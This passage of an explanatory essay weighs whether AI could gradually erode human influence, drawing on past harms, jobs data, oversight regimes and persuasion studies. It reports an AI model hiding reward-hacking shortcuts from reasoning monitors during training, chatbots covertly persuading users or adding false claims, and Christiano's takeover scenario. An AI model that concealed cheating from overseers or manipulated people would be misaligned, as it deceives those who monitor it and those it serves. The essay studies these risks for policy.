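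AI is only one possible cause. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Their best evidence for AI compares industries. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the broader economy. This is more informative than the national total because it compares workers who are more exposed to AI with those who are less exposed. But some industries that use AI heavily, such as software, also hired unusually fast during the pandemic, so they had more hiring to reverse. Comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times would better separate the effect of AI from that reversal.

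The researchers' sponsors have interests too. Boak lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the main partners of RAISE US. It is unclear which way any bias would run. A group that exists to help displaced workers has a reason to find displacement, while AI companies might prefer a finding that interest rates are to blame.

People who miss out on jobs because of AI are hard to organise, since they cannot identify themselves. A graduate who gets no job offer cannot know whether the cause was an AI system, a high interest rate or a better candidate. Irving Selikoff traced the deaths of asbestos workers through union records, but nobody keeps a list of the people firms would have hired without AI. Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, has "almost no confidence" that the federal government will deal with the problem, according to The Harvard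 Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026).

Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, that would show only that employers need fewer office workers, an early step in Kulveit's argument, and not that people had lost influence over their employers or their government. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023, so employers still needed many other workers.

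### How long people would have to respond

Christiano expected the loss of control to take much less time than the decades that "gradual" may suggest. In the discussion of the essay, Christiano wrote that the period when people were losing control might look brief to an onlooker, and that AI systems might take over by force perhaps a year later. Recognising the danger of lead took 57 years. Researchers accepted the danger of thalidomide within about a year because the injury it caused was rare and obvious. AI could cause a harm as hard to see as lead poisoning in as little time as it took to recognise the danger of thalidomide.

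A visible accident might speed up the response, but Christiano points out that if developers keep fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized failure to alert everyone else.

Waiting could also make this correction harder. Substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons and coal power became cheaper as engineers worked on them. The most direct substitute for AI is to have people do the work again, which becomes harder as skills disappear. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and students to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace. A law firm that hires no junior lawyers for ten years will have few experienced ones to put back in charge. AI that works under closer human direction could be a better substitute if it performs nearly as well.

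Competition adds to this entrenchment. A country that restricted AI while others did not could fall behind economically and militarily. The ozone treaty reduced a similar problem by restricting trade with countries that did not join, but no country needed chlorofluorocarbons to defend itself.

Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to reverse their loss of influence to AI, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly AI systems, would not want them to. If that is right, even a fairly low probability of such a loss could justify early action, as it can for any harm that continues after its cause is removed. If Shulman is right, however, people who still had reliable AI could reverse the loss faster than they reversed past harms.

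### Oversight in late 2026

AI now has counterparts to most of the mechanisms that corrected earlier harms. The *International AI Safety Report* reviews published research for about 30 governments, and its 2026 edition covers effects on jobs and human autonomy. The UN General Assembly also created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. But neither informs a treaty like the Montreal Protocol, whose members must regularly reconsider binding limits.

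Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). The EU's code of practice for these models asks companies to assess the risk of "loss of control", which it defines as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. But people could gradually lose influence even if every model obeyed its owner.

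In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Testing a model for 30 days might reveal that it can help someone build a weapon, but cannot reveal what will happen after thousands of firms hand decisions to it. Similarly, a laboratory test of chlorofluorocarbons in the 1930s could not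 have revealed the effect of worldwide use.

A lawsuit requires an injured person. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death, sued OpenAI. A revised EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable when a defect injures someone or damages property. Neither approach gives citizens a claim when their government becomes less responsive.

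AI companies also hold much of the evidence. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data from Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

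The asbestos companies that paid for Leroy Gardner's mouse experiments kept his cancer findings out of print. METR, by contrast, could publish its conclusion, and it also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This arrangement is much better, but other researchers still cannot check most of the evidence. METR assessed the speed of progress, so its findings help estimate how long people may have to respond but provide little evidence of how much influence they have lost.

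### How much evidence should come before rules

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI, because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate. They advised governments not to act on such estimates.

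Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence favours harms that are already easy to study. Companies choose what to disclose. After its Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Laboratory tests also reveal more about a single model's behaviour than about its effects on society, and past data cannot reveal a harm that has never happened. Casper and his co-authors therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals for such rules.

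Casper's team also compares recent calls for more evidence with similar statements from a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965 and a climate sceptic writing in 1990. The resemblance is a reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it is weak evidence about AI itself, because people could have called for more evidence about saccharin and been right. The team makes a better point about disclosure. Five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path* had ties to AI or technology companies that the article did not list. A general note that some affiliations were missing was added later.

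The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Bommasani's high standard applies to policies that are hard to reverse, while Casper's team mainly wants governments to require information. Bommasani was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and Narayanan reviewed a draft. That report accepts modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm. It recommends that companies publish more about their models, that outsiders test them, and that governments protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harm.

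Governments and experts still disagree about how far policy should go beyond collecting information. The case for strict limits to prevent a gradual loss of influence is weak at present, because nobody has measured the loss and limits would mean giving up real benefits. The case for requiring information is much stronger, since such requirements cost little and governments can easily reverse them. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* similarly argues that uncertainty about the scale of job losses is no excuse for withholding policies that would help workers now.

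Current information rules would still leave out most of what Christiano and Kulveit describe. The California report expressly excluded AI's effects on work. The state law that followed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, but it defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

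## When the technology shapes the information that correction needs

Rules that make companies publish information help only if people can still find, understand and judge it. None of the products in the seven cases interfered much with those abilities. A smoker could read the Surgeon General's report as well as anyone else, and asbestos did not affect how the evidence reached the jurors in Borel's case. Lead is a partial exception because it slightly lowered the intelligence of whole populations, including the scientists and officials who had to notice the harm, though it did not make them more inclined to defend leaded gasoline.

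### The argument

AI could interfere much more, because it does some of the reading, writing and reasoning that correction requires. The argument has three steps:

1. Scientists, journalists, courts and voters corrected past harms, and they could think about the evidence without using the harmful product.
2. The same groups increasingly rely on AI to search, summarise, write and advise, and AI can change what they believe.
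3. If AI causes a slow harm, it may therefore also weaken people's ability to notice the harm and agree on a response.

AI use is growing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. AI also writes a growing share of social media posts, and users call on it during public political debates.

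The argument requires more than heavy use of AI systems. The systems must also be biased in a way that hides the harm, and people must lack other ways of checking. An AI system that summarised every study accurately would make harms easier to notice.

Such a lean could arise without anyone intending it. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano distinguishes making a person feel less uncertain from increasing the person's knowledge. Developers who train a chatbot on ratings that users give right after a conversation are mostly measuring the feeling. Companies could also create a lean on purpose. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that profit from replacing people with AI to spend some of those profits on influencing public opinion and policy, which would help them replace more people.

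### Magazines that ran cigarette advertisements

Cigarette advertising once helped fund many of the magazines that could have warned readers about smoking. *Cigarette advertising and magazine coverage of the hazards of smoking* (Warner, Goldenhar and McLaughlin, 1992) examined 99 American magazines over 25 years. In a given year, a magazine without cigarette advertisements had an 11.9% chance of publishing an article on the risks of smoking, compared with 8.3% for a magazine that carried them. For women's magazines, the figures were 11.7% and 5.0%.

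Magazines that refused cigarette advertisements may have had editors who cared more about health anyway, so advertising money may not explain the whole gap. Individual cases are just as hard to interpret. Okie's *Tobacco Ads Snuff Out Anti-smoking Articles* reports that the *Ladies' Home Journal* cut every reference to smoking from a commissioned article on women's health, and that *The New Republic* dropped a commissioned article about how cigarette advertising influenced the press. The editors denied that advertising was the reason. *Covering Cancer?*, an exhibition of newsweeklies with cancer on the front cover and cigarettes on the back, concedes that the advertisers' influence "can only be hinted at".

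Still, women who read these magazines probably learned less about smoking than they would have otherwise. But they could learn about it from *Reader's Digest*, which took no cigarette advertising and had been publishing articles on smoking and cancer since the early 1950s. The advertisers also had no influence over Doll and Hill's calculations. AI, however, could affect the study, the article about it and the summary that a reader sees instead of the article.

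### Social media companies and their data

Social media is a closer precedent, because the companies decide which posts people see and hold the data that researchers need to study the effects. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers' browsers, saying the researchers had broken its privacy rules. A month later, other researchers learned that a large dataset from Facebook had left out about half of its American users. Facebook called the omission a mistake.

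Outsiders got some of the best evidence from a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, who released thousands of internal documents in autumn 2021. On one slide, company researchers had written that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. Scientists still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, partly because they have had so little access to the companies' data. The European Union now requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

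These companies did more to delay measurement of the harm than to keep people from suspecting it. Parents, journalists and legislators complained loudly about social media, often on the platforms themselves, and about 40 American states sued Facebook's parent company in 2023. The platforms ranked users' posts but did not write most of them.

### How well AI persuades

Hackenburg's team tested whether AI is better than skilled human persuaders at changing opinions. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a nonpolitical topic. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

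| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had lost to the AI, and they still trailed it after being coached with it. The AI normally wrote almost 300 words within a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to similar limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, so a persuader could apparently gain by adding false claims.

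When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the earlier *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent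 of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an open debate.

How much a 1-point effect matters depends on whether it accumulates. If every eight weeks added another point and nothing faded, opinion would move 26 points in four years. If half of the accumulated effect faded every eight weeks, the total would never exceed 2 points. The fading that Hackenburg's team measured makes the smaller figure more plausible. But even 2 points could decide a close vote if every popular chatbot leaned the same way.

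Real campaigns have had little success with AI persuasion so far. American campaigns used AI text messages in 2026 to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters targeted. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterm elections, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This rules out an overwhelming effect from the advertising but not a small one, because too many other things affect an election.

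People who ask an AI system for advice have already chosen to listen, so they lack the usual defence of ignoring the persuader. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants argued less, and changed their minds more, when they believed their partner was an AI system, although AI wrote the replies in every case. Many participants saw no point in arguing with something that could not change its mind. Labelling messages as AI-generated may not help much. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which telling people that AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive.

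The eight-week experiment is the best evidence against this argument but addresses only part of it. The chatbot argued about a policy on which people already had a view. A gradual loss of influence would involve questions that most people have never considered, such as how a tax office uses AI to choose whom to audit. Hackenburg's team found that AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among participants who knew less about the issue. The experiment also tested only arguments, and a chatbot could influence people without arguing by never mentioning a critical study.

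### Measures that stop working

A proxy works as long as nobody can improve it without also improving the thing it represents. Blood lead was a good proxy because refiners could lower the readings only by putting less lead in gasoline. People can often improve a proxy in other ways, and they tend to find those ways once someone rewards them for the number. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart.

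Machine learning can make a proxy unreliable in the same way. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as writing a program that passes its tests without doing its job. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

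Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end. Its written reasoning would have included 888 of them at the start and about 801 at the end. A developer who relied on that reasoning would think cheating had fallen by 10%, although it had risen by 26%. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, from 112 to about 459.

This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

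Indicators of human influence could fail in the same way if developers trained AI systems to improve them. Auditors would therefore need some measures that developers never use in training and would have to keep the details of those measures secret.

Institutions made their own measures unreliable long before AI. Tobias Baumann, in the discussion of *What failure looks like*, called this a perennial problem that AI might make better or worse. Christiano replied by pointing again to machine learning's reliance on trial and error.

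### How AI could help people correct harms

AI could also speed up the stages of correction that took longest. The Drug Enforcement Administration, for example, made poor use of its opioid shipment records. An AI system could search such records every day and alert the agency, state officials and reporters. AI might also have found the pattern among the first asbestos victims sooner, though it could not have shortened the decades between exposure and illness.

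AI can correct false beliefs too. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points, even when the researchers told it only to provide facts and counterarguments, and not to persuade. The effect was much weaker when the AI had to persuade without evidence. But AI can also spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI raised belief as well as lowering it, and participants trusted it more when it promoted the conspiracy. A later correction reversed the increase in belief. An instruction to state only accurate information made the AI much worse at misleading people, so a great deal depends on who gives the instructions.

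**Rival systems.** In the discussion of Christiano's essay, Richard Ngo argued that the most influential AI systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and would therefore police one another. Wei Dai replied that many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century without much coordination. Ngo's argument is about catastrophes, but competing systems could also check one another's summaries and advice.

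How well this works depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose a scientist, a journalist, a regulator, a judge and a legislator each have a 30% chance of missing a problem. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about once in 400 times. If they all rely on the same AI summary, and it has a 30% chance of missing the problem, all five will miss it 30% of the time. Using different companies' models should help, but perhaps less than it appears. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set of tests.

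Carl Shulman replied that partial failure would not last long. His view depends on people using fairly well-aligned AI, meaning AI that mostly does what they want, to improve alignment and reverse damage such as manipulative social media feeds. He allowed for one mixed outcome, in which AI systems take over some countries while people keep control of others.

The commenter SoerenMind objected that fairly well-aligned systems might pursue the wrong goal when people ask them to improve alignment. The plan would then work only if people could check the proposed solutions, and if they could do that, supervising AI would be fairly easy anyway. In his reply, Shulman also assumes that the people who control the best AI want to reverse the damage. Facebook's managers could have made their feeds less manipulative without better AI, but they needed a reason to accept less use of the product, just as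 refiners needed a reason to stop using lead.

### Evidence that would favour each side

Researchers could test much of this without waiting for a catastrophe:

| Question | Result that would support the argument | Result that would support the replies |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to small shifts in opinion over several years? | They accumulate | They fade or cancel out |
| How do chatbots summarise research critical of their makers? | They omit more of it than of other research | They treat both alike |
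| Do rival models make the same mistakes? | Mostly | Rarely |
| Who finds problems with AI first? | People who work without it | People who use it |
| What happens after someone exposes a manipulative system? | Its owner keeps using it | Its owner or a regulator corrects it quickly |

The test of summaries would be cheap. Researchers could ask a chatbot to summarise studies that criticise its maker and similar studies that criticise other companies, then count how often it leaves out the main finding. If it omitted 20% of the findings about its maker and 10% of the others, about 200 summaries of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could use the public version of the chatbot, without the company's permission or data.
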